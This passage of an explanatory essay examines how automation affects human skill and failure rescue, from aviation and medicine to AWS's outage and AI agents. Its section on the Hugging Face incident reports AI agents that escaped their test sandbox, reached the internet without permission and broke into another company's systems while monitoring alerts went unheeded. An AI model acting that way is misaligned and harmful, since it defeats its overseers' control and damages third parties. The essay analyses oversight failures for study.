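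These results are more consistent with those of Casner and colleagues than they first appear. Casner and colleagues recorded an error on the approach only when the needle showing the pilot's deviation reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues measured fractions of one division. A 747 pilot could be quite rusty by Haslbeck's standard and still pass by Casner's. Gillen (2010) also used licence standards, and found in *Diminishing Skills?* that airline pilots fell below them on basic instrument manoeuvres. Pilots who rarely fly by hand seem to become less precise but can usually still control the aircraft, at least in the conditions tested. Their ability to work out what is wrong seems more easily lost, though the evidence comes mainly from one small study.

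### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to fly by hand and diagnose a fault at the same time. On the night of 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The times below are from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

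| Time | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | Speed readings become wrong, probably because of ice in the sensors; the autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:40 | About 1 min 30 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is stalled |
| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. To recover, he needed to lower the nose and keep it down. He made some movements in that direction but did not hold them. The original fault had lasted only about a minute, but the aircraft fell to the sea with its nose high, killing all 228 people on board.

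People who worry about lost flying skills often cite this accident. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar give it as an example of poor manual flying caused by a lack of recent practice and training. The investigators listed inappropriate control inputs among the causes, which fits that explanation. But most of the crew failures they listed were failures of thinking. The pilots did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, recognise that a stall was approaching, or diagnose the stall when it came.

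The co-pilots may never have learned to fly by hand at high altitude, rather than having lost the skill through lack of practice. Neither had been trained to do so with unreliable speed readings. The autopilot normally flies the cruise, where the air is thin and an aircraft responds differently than it does near the ground. If they never had the skill, more hand-flown approaches might not have helped them much.

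Besides the flickering readings that Clewley and Nixon had in mind, the stall warning was also misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds although the aircraft was still stalled. The aircraft's computers ignored the angle of attack whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the reading is normally meaningless at such speeds. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

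We can't tell from one accident how much each of these problems contributed, and there may be no single answer. In a hypothetical group of 100 crews with little practice and confusing displays, 20 might lose control after this failure. If either more practice or better displays alone would reduce that number to 5, we could fairly attribute 15 of the 20 losses to the lack of practice, or 15 of the same 20 to the displays. Researchers would need to compare all three groups to learn even this, and flight 447 provides only one crew from the first group.

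Comparisons with other flights help a little. The BEA examined earlier cases in which Airbus crews lost their speed readings in the cruise and kept control. Those crews presumably had ordinary airline training too, so ice and ordinary training do not by themselves explain the crash of flight 447. But those crews did not stall the aircraft, so they never had to interpret a warning that stopped and started. The 747 pilots in the simulator also struggled with false speeds, but they too had spent most of their careers flying with automation.

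### Doctors without the software

A medical study tested more directly how skilled people perform without AI after they have had its help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

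Before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients during colonoscopies. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be much smaller or larger. After adjustment for factors such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

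This was an observational study, and something else may have changed when the doctors started using the AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after, counting those done with it. Busier doctors may look less carefully. He also doubted that doctors with many years' experience would lose their skills within three months.

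Another figure from the study supports his caution. When doctors used the AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below their rate without it in the first period. If the AI helps at all, something else lowered the rate. The doctors' skills might have declined enough to affect examinations both with and without the AI, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would produce the same pattern.

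Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and so searched less actively when none could appear. A doctor could break that habit within a few days of learning about it, while a lost skill would take longer to recover. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, keep their workloads equal, then test everyone without it, and again after a few weeks of unaided work.

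### Skills people never learn

The pilots and doctors in these studies had learned their jobs before the automation arrived or had trained extensively without it. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand skills may therefore not hold for pilots whose early training puts less emphasis on flying by hand.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of programmers learning a new skill. The 52 participants, mostly early in their careers, knew the language Python but had to complete short tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) they didn't know. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete answers. All of them then took a quiz without the AI.

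The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. The difference is fairly large, at about 0.74 standard deviations, though with 52 people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a gap that small could be chance. The AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code. A likely reason is that the people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

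Among the people who used the AI, those who asked it to explain ideas or questioned it about the code it had written tended to score well, while those who simply handed over the task scored badly. However, Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, so the difference may arise because more curious programmers both ask better questions and learn more. Only a few people worked in each way.

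The trial measured learning from a single session, with the quiz straight afterwards. It can't tell us whether the gap would persist after months at work, when the AI group might have gone back and learned what they needed. It also used a chat assistant, and a programmer who delegates whole projects to an AI agent may see even less of the code. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the company had no obvious interest in this result.)

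*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) reports a similar result from a larger experiment in mathematics. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help during practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, largely removed the harm. The pupils, subject and software all differed from those in the programming trial, so this is not a replication, but it makes it less likely that the trial's result was a fluke.

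Programmers, by contrast, often say they gain skills when they work with AI. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI allows them to do. About 37 per cent described work that had previously been beyond their reach, and developers reported learning new skills along the way. They may be right, because someone who tries more kinds of work has more chances to learn. But completing a task with help doesn't show that a person could do it alone, and people judge their own skills poorly, as Gillen's pilots did when they rated themselves higher than their flying justified.

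### Skills nobody needs again

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few people mind that most drivers can't start a car with a hand crank, and an airline that made every pilot practise with obsolete equipment would waste their time. Perhaps some of the 747 pilots' failures with radio beacons also involved skills they no longer need.

Whether lost skill matters depends on who does the job when the automation stops. Nobody needs the old skill if the automation never hands the task back, or if there is a safe way to manage without either the automation or the skill. If an airliner's navigation computer fails near an airport, a controller with radar may be able to tell the crew which headings to fly. Where that help is reliable, a pilot can safely be slow at navigating by radio beacons. But a controller can't tell her which of her airspeed readings is false, and the autopilot is likely to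 disconnect when the readings disagree, leaving her to fly by hand.

A clinic whose detection software breaks down can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy. It can't do that when the software is running but missing adenomas, because the doctor has no sign that she needs to look harder. Similarly, a programmer building a throwaway prototype doesn't need to know her code in detail. If the same code runs a hospital's drug orders and starts giving wrong doses, she can switch it off only if the hospital has another way to handle the orders.

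Automation hands a task back so rarely that any one operator can easily come to believe it never will. Suppose it happens once in 100,000 flights. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would expect to wait 200 years for it, so practice looks pointless to her. But an airline with 1,000 flights a day would expect it about every 100 days, and it can't know in advance which pilots will need the skill.

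## Does better routine performance make failures harder to rescue?

Pilots with a more reliable autopilot have to step in less often but may perform worse when they do. Human-factors researchers call this combination the lumberjack effect. In a talk for NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree that helps while it stands but does harm when it falls, and falls harder the taller it is.

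The height of the tree stands for the degree of automation. Researchers often divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Hospital software might flag an abnormal heart rate, combine it with other symptoms to reach a diagnosis, recommend a drug, and run the pump that delivers it. The degree of automation rises when the software does more of the work at one stage or takes on a later stage.

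The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation makes people and machines perform better together in routine conditions but worse after the automation fails. Brittleness, by contrast, concerns the machine's own performance. If two autopilots failed at the same moment and in the same way, the hypothesis would still predict a worse recovery by the crew whose autopilot had been doing more of the job.

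### Why people might get worse at rescuing

The simplest explanation is that people check good automation less. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds. An operator who checks every job spends about 33 minutes for each fault she finds if one job in 100 goes wrong, and about 56 hours if one in 10,000 does. She would be sensible to check less as faults become rarer, especially with other work waiting. Researchers still argue about whether to call this complacency, but they can measure the drop in checking.

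The person who takes over from the software may also know less about the situation. To choose a drug herself, a doctor has to look up the patient's other medicines and recent test results. If software chooses it, she can approve the choice without looking at any of them, and she won't have them in mind if the software stops working.

Finally, an operator who has seen very few failures has had little practice at noticing them. They might check every reading and still not recognise an abnormal one as a fault. These problems add to any loss of skill at the job itself.

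### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people catch malfunctions that automation misses. Volunteers flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The system always caught 14 of them for some volunteers and always caught nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two.

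People detected 82 per cent of the malfunctions their automation missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when its reliability was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very well in both conditions.

The experiment is good evidence that people with other work to do check steady automation less. It is weaker evidence for the lumberjack effect, because it compared steady automation with changeable automation rather than more automation with less. The failures were also far more common than in most real jobs. Even the better system missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, while an airline pilot might go years without encountering such a failure.

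*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concluded that drivers who do something unrelated to driving while using either kind of automation know less about the situation than manual drivers. Evidence about partly automated cars is less consistent. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, while others did not (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

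Endsley and Kiris (1995) varied how much of the deciding an expert system did in a navigation task. After the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions and had understood the situation less well. These problems were smaller for people who had kept some of the deciding for themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been passively receiving answers instead of working them out.

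### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments like these are small, and their results conflict. Wickens and three colleagues therefore combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, later summarised and defended. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers converted each one to rankings. They ranked the systems in an experiment by degree of automation, ranked them again by how well people performed, and calculated how far the two orders agreed. Without ties, the calculation is

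$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

An experiment with three systems has three pairs to compare. If the more automated system did better in two pairs and worse in one, $\tau$ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A value of 1 means the more automated system did better in every pair, and −1 means it did worse in every pair.

| Measure | Experiments | Average $\tau$ with degree of automation |
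|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The table has evidence for both halves of the hypothesis, but the evidence that more automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence that it worsens performance during breakdowns. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse with more automation. The researchers also used a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. It gave a probability of 0.03 that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

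Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that a doctor is better prepared for a software failure if the software gives her a diagnosis and lets her choose the drug.

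The −0.90 figure is less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The idea about where performance suffers is therefore promising, but other laboratories need to test it.

A related experiment gives it some support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and the pilot either kept control of the weapon or left that to the computer too. Pilots who kept control responded faster on a separate monitoring task. Those flying fully by hand made the most tracking errors, so some automation helped. But we can't tell from the faster responses how the pilots would have coped if the computer had failed.

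The meta-analysis is also limited because students took part in all but four of the experiments, and because rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size. A buyer needs to know whether operators rescue slightly fewer failures or half as many, but a value of −0.34 is consistent with both.

### When the automation keeps giving answers

The meta-analysis counted automation as failing only when it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. An operator knows she has to take over when a system stops working, but she may not realize it if the system keeps producing plausible answers.

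Layton, Smith and McCoy studied this problem in work published in 1994 and 1997. They gave aviation professionals a computer that helped them reroute flights around bad weather. In one version, they sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, they could ask for a route within limits they set. In the most automated version, the computer proposed a route as soon as the weather problem appeared.

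The planner was brittle because it did not account for uncertainty in weather forecasts. In one scenario it therefore recommended a poor route, and people who saw the recommendation were more likely to choose that route than people who had sketched their own. The recommendation affected how they assessed the weather and which alternatives they considered, even though they were experts and could reject it.

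In a hypothetical case, two storms are forecast to stay 60 miles apart, and the planner routes the aircraft between them. A pilot sketching her own route first asks where the storms might go. She sees that the gap would shrink to 20 miles if each drifted 20 miles towards the other, so she goes around. If she starts with the planner's route instead, she asks whether it is acceptable. The route is acceptable according to the forecast, so she may never ask how far the storms could move.

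The second pilot does check the route, but against the same forecast that misled the planner. An extra hour of practice at flying by hand would not help her, because the damage happens before she would think of taking over, while there is still plenty of time.

These studies show that expertise does not reliably protect against bad advice that arrives first. They don't show that pilots would be better off without the planner. If it gave good advice in 49 storms out of 50, the time and fuel it saved might well outweigh one poor route, provided that route was only slow and bumpy.

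### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

The strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from the nuclear industry. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argued that researchers had drawn conclusions about complex work from simple laboratory tasks, and tested the hypothesis with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room.

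Eight crews followed procedures using software that guided them and, at higher degrees of automation, carried out more of the steps. Each crew worked once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation. They began with a routine test of the pressure relief system that took about half an hour, during which one relief valve stuck open. Later, a disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system into use again, and the crews had to close another valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

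More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the stuck valve or change their workload. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the hypothesis, mainly because the failure was in a valve rather than in the procedure software. Software that helps people manage faults might well keep helping when a valve sticks. To test the hypothesis, the software itself would have to become unavailable or recommend a wrong step.

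This definition of failure seems too strict because it would leave out the 737 MAX accidents, in which the software worked as designed on a bad sensor reading. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) also uses aviation incidents to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly.

A more important difference between the nuclear experiment and the MAX is that the experiment's software could not go on to the next step when the valve stuck, which gave the crew an obvious sign of trouble. MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and the software in the experiment more or less did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about automation that silently carries on.

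The measure of situation awareness was also weak. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning have defended the questionnaire as a cheaper way to measure what an earlier eye-tracking method captured. The eye-tracking method agreed moderately with an established test of awareness in two studies, but this doesn't show that the questionnaire works.

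The statistical evidence for the rise in awareness was also modest. Jamieson and Skraaning's research slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), report a p-value of 0.05 for the overall difference between conditions. A test for a steady rise gave stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.01.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to reveal a decline in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection better than they did the others. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), they added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, but it could have missed a smaller one.

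The crews reported more difficulty working with the more automated procedures and felt further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight. Operators may dislike software because it is new, so the reports don't prove that rescue got worse. But they might be an early sign of trouble that a scenario with an obvious fault would not reveal.

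Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. In an earlier experiment by the same research programme, which measured both, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures and did no worse when something failed. That result is consistent with automation improving routine work without making failures harder to handle, but most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they could ignore the software.

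### Other evidence from realistic work

More than one experiment supports Jamieson and Skraaning's position. In a 2009 study that they reanalysed, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when an operator had lost track of what the plant was doing. They found 17 probable cases among 144, had experts examine those, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

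Jamieson and Skraaning also list six studies with professional participants or realistic simulators, and report no significant decline in recovery from failure in any of them. But some of these studies were too small to detect a decline. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) tested only six participants, who were slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16). Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 air traffic controllers, who tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = 0.14). Neither result is convincing alone. Both are in the direction of the lumberjack effect, but a critic picked them out while looking for such trends.

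The list also includes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who tested airline pilots in a full-scale simulator with an aid for dealing with ice. Jamieson and Skraaning scored the experiment only on routine performance. Wickens and his colleagues had cited it as an example of the full trade-off, in which pilots did better when the aid worked and worse when it failed. So at least one study of professionals in a realistic setting supports the trade-off, and the failure in that study was bad advice rather than a complete breakdown.

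More recent nuclear research has not settled the question. Experiments published in 2021 compared paper, electronic and computerised emergency procedures. People using the most automated procedures performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. This contradicts Jamieson and Skraaning's result on awareness, but it doesn't show that people rescued fewer failures.

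Part of the difficulty is that researchers keep testing similar failures. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 driving studies and found only two that used what Skraaning and Jamieson call a systemic failure, in which the automation works but has bad inputs or is outside the conditions it was built for. In most of the failures they classified, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. They also noted that many of the studies used similar takeover scenarios. Performance in those scenarios may poorly predict how drivers handle systemic failures, because a driver who hears a takeover alarm doesn't have to discover the problem herself.

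Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that simple experiments can predict performance in complex work. They prefer to build up principles from observations of real work. Their doubt may be too pessimistic, but they have shown that the lumberjack effect does not always occur. More automation can leave a professional crew no worse at handling an obvious fault. The laboratory studies make it likely that people will handle failures worse when they have other things to do and the automation chooses actions for them. Nobody has yet run a large experiment with professionals on the most worrying case, in which highly automated software silently gets something wrong.

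### If automation makes rescue harder, why are airliners safer?

People who doubt that the lumberjack effect matters in practice can point to airline accident rates. Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations. The first entered service in the 1950s, and the second had better autopilots. The third, from the early 1980s, added computerised displays and flight management systems. The fourth, from 1988, added computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, with envelope protection. The first generation had roughly a few fatal accidents per million flights over its service life, and the fourth has had about one per ten million flights. The second and third are in between.

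These figures count against the view that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, and the accident reports described so far don't change that. Gawron (2019) documented 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and more than half involved crews who had lost track of what was happening. A list like that shows how automation contributes to accidents, but not how many accidents automation prevented, or how often a crew noticed the same problem, fixed it and landed with nothing to report.

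Automation is also involved in almost every modern airline accident because almost every modern airliner uses it. Similarly, where nearly everyone wears a seat belt, most people who die in road accidents may be wearing one, even though seat belts save lives.

The falling rates are strong evidence that newer aircraft are safer, but comparing aircraft generations doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from automation. Engines became more reliable over the same decades. Ground proximity warnings spread, and crews got better training, weather information and help from air traffic control. Older aircraft are also more likely to fly for airlines with less money for maintenance and training. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's judgement that automation contributed substantially is still reasonable.

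Falling accident rates also don't show that rescue is easy. This kind of accident requires both a failure and an unsuccessful rescue, so the rate could fall because failures are rarer or because crews rescue more of them. Suppose an old aircraft has 30 dangerous failures per million flights and its crews fail to rescue 10 per cent of them, causing three accidents per million. A new aircraft has 0.3 failures per million, and its crews fail to rescue a third of them. Its accident rate is 0.1 per million, a thirtieth of the old one, even though each failure is more than three times as likely to end in an accident.

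Another new aircraft might have three failures per million flights, with crews who rescue all but one in 30. Its accident rate would also be 0.1 per million. To tell these two aircraft apart, an airline would have to count the failures its crews rescued as well as those they didn't. The BEA did something like this when it looked for other Airbus crews who had lost their speed readings and kept control.

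### Fewer failures, fewer rescues

A company deciding whether to buy better automation can compare expected losses:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{failures} \times (1 - \text{share rescued}) \times \text{cost of each unrescued failure}.$$

Suppose a chemical company's old controllers fail 100 times a year across all its plants. Operators rescue 90 of these failures, and each of the other ten costs £1 million. New controllers would fail ten times a year, but operators would rescue only half of those failures.

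| Controllers | Failures a year | Share rescued | Unrescued failures | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 90% | 10 | £10 million |
| New | 10 | 50% | 5 | £5 million |
| Old, with better operators | 100 | 99% | 1 | £1 million |

The lumberjack effect is severe here, but the company should still buy the new controllers. They have one-tenth as many failures, so even if operators rescued none of them, the new controllers could not do worse than the old ones, as long as each unrescued failure still cost £1 million.

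The last row reverses the decision, because if operators had been rescuing 99 per cent of the old failures, the new controllers would raise the expected loss from £1 million to £5 million. For the company to break even, operators would have to rescue 90 per cent of the new failures. So a company with excellent operators has the most to lose from automation that weakens their ability to step in, and it may not know this, because successful rescues seldom appear in its accounts.

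Each failure may also cost more, because a new controller with more authority might do more damage before anyone stops it. If an unrescued failure cost £3 million instead of £1 million, the new controllers' expected loss would be £15 million, and the company in the first row would be better off keeping the old ones.

Rarer failures also make it less valuable to rescue a larger share of them. With the old controllers, rescuing an extra percentage point of failures saves £1 million a year. With the new ones, it saves £100,000 if each failure costs £1 million, so the company has less reason to pay for training or better displays. Raising the share rescued from 50 to 90 per cent would still save £4 million a year, and the company should pay for any improvement that achieves this for less.

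## Do AI agents and automated online services fail in the same way?

Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, interfered with each other and erased the internet addresses of a major database. The automation could not restore them, and engineers spent much of the next day dealing with the consequences. These details come from AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

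The database service, DynamoDB, stores data for customers and for many other AWS services. Computers find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System, which works like an address book. DynamoDB relies on a large and changing set of machines, so AWS automated the updates to DynamoDB's entries in the system. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new list of addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the lists. If one copy fails, the others can continue.

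Before an Enactor starts applying a list, it checks once that the list is newer than the one in use. That night, one Enactor passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a faster Enactor applied the newest. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's entry and, without checking again, replaced the newest list with its own, much older one. The fast Enactor, which was deleting old lists as part of its normal clean-up, deleted the list that the slow one had just applied, leaving DynamoDB's entry empty.

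Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Both Enactors followed their instructions. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another list. Running three copies protected AWS if one broke down, but not if two working copies undid each other's work.

### Fourteen and a half hours

| Pacific time | Event | Time since the start |
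|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Computers can no longer find DynamoDB | 0 |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to the address records | 50 min |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes get key internal tools working again | 1 h 27 min |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses | 2 h 37 min |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers begin to start up again | 5 h 40 min |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS considers the event over | 14 h 32 min |

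Engineers restored the addresses in less than a fifth of the total time. They spent the rest dealing with after-effects, which began in the system that manages AWS's physical servers. This system holds a "lease" on each server, a claim it has to keep renewing, which requires DynamoDB. Leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many to renew that its attempts timed out, and the failed attempts created more work.

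Suppose a manager can handle 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. It clears a queue of 800 in eight minutes. If 8,000 arrive together, it completes 1,000 before the other 7,000 expire and have to join the queue again. If it also spends time on expired requests, it can work at full speed and complete almost none in time. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After several attempts, its engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which emptied the queues.

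Later that morning, AWS's automatic health checks made things worse. New machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its checks, and the automation kept removing it. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the equipment back into service. Switching it off was a good remedy because the equipment could run without the checks.

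Bainbridge's point that people cope better when automation fails obviously also applies to software that depends on other software. AWS had designed the customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system's responses failed. Instead, the system returned invalid responses, and the site relied on them and locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

The outage fits parts of the pattern well. The Enactors could change live records without anyone's approval, and nobody could correct the result through the automation. One fault spread to several, as Woods and Patterson describe, though AWS gives no measure of how much harder the engineers' work became.

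The time budget was different from a pilot's. AWS mentions no warning before the addresses disappeared, so the engineers probably had no chance to prevent the outage. They could only shorten it. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{harm} = \text{harm per minute} \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}}).$$

When an online service's losses grow minute by minute, as Knight Capital's did, better feedback and controls are worth having even if they come too late to prevent the failure. If an outage costs £10,000 a minute, an engineer who finds the cause ten minutes sooner saves £100,000, whether the outage lasts one hour or ten. By contrast, a pilot who needs 70 seconds but has only 50 gains nothing by getting ten seconds faster.

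### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described what it knew, and when it knew it, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to earlier activity by agents; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
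| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the break-in begins |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
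| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose models were behind it. An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts detected the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut off access on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

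The alert of 19 July came about eleven and a half days after the activity started, and OpenAI's staff took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. But OpenAI had seen a related problem on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If its staff had paused the tests then until they understood the problem, they might well have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI was therefore not short of time in the way the crew at Strasbourg was, and it could have paused a test without putting anyone in danger. The main problem was that the people in charge did not understand what they were seeing. An internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet when it was not allowed to, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see why it mattered that agents were exchanging messages. Observability was therefore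 low even though OpenAI had data about the problem.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but notes that it now has the benefit of hindsight. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. If 199 out of 200 had, the staff's choice was understandable, but it could still have been wrong, because a needless pause delays testing by a few hours and a break-in can do far more harm.

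OpenAI has since changed the default, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is false. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it said so after learning what the monitors needed to detect.

The incident is weak evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use. The agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

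### The case for continuity

Mica Endsley, who studied how people perform after an expert system fails, argued in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI. She also added new ironies. More capable AI is harder to understand, so people struggle to work out its limits and decide when to rely on it. And the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how trustworthy it is.

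Endsley applied decades of research on automation to a newer technology, and AI agents have become much more capable since she wrote. Evidence about agents themselves supports some parts of her argument better than others.

### Who gives an agent its authority?

The designers of an airliner decide when its computers can overrule the pilot, but the user of an AI agent often decides how much the agent may do without asking. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, users can approve each action or let the agent approve everything automatically.

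Anthropic studied these choices in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did so in over 40 per cent, according to a summary of the findings posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers.

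Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than newer users do, which suggests that they are still paying attention. An unofficial summary, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, puts the interruption rate at 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions behind them and about 9 per cent for experienced users. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but someone who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt to stop it. Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently, by watching the work and stepping in when it looks wrong. The two groups may also differ because people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

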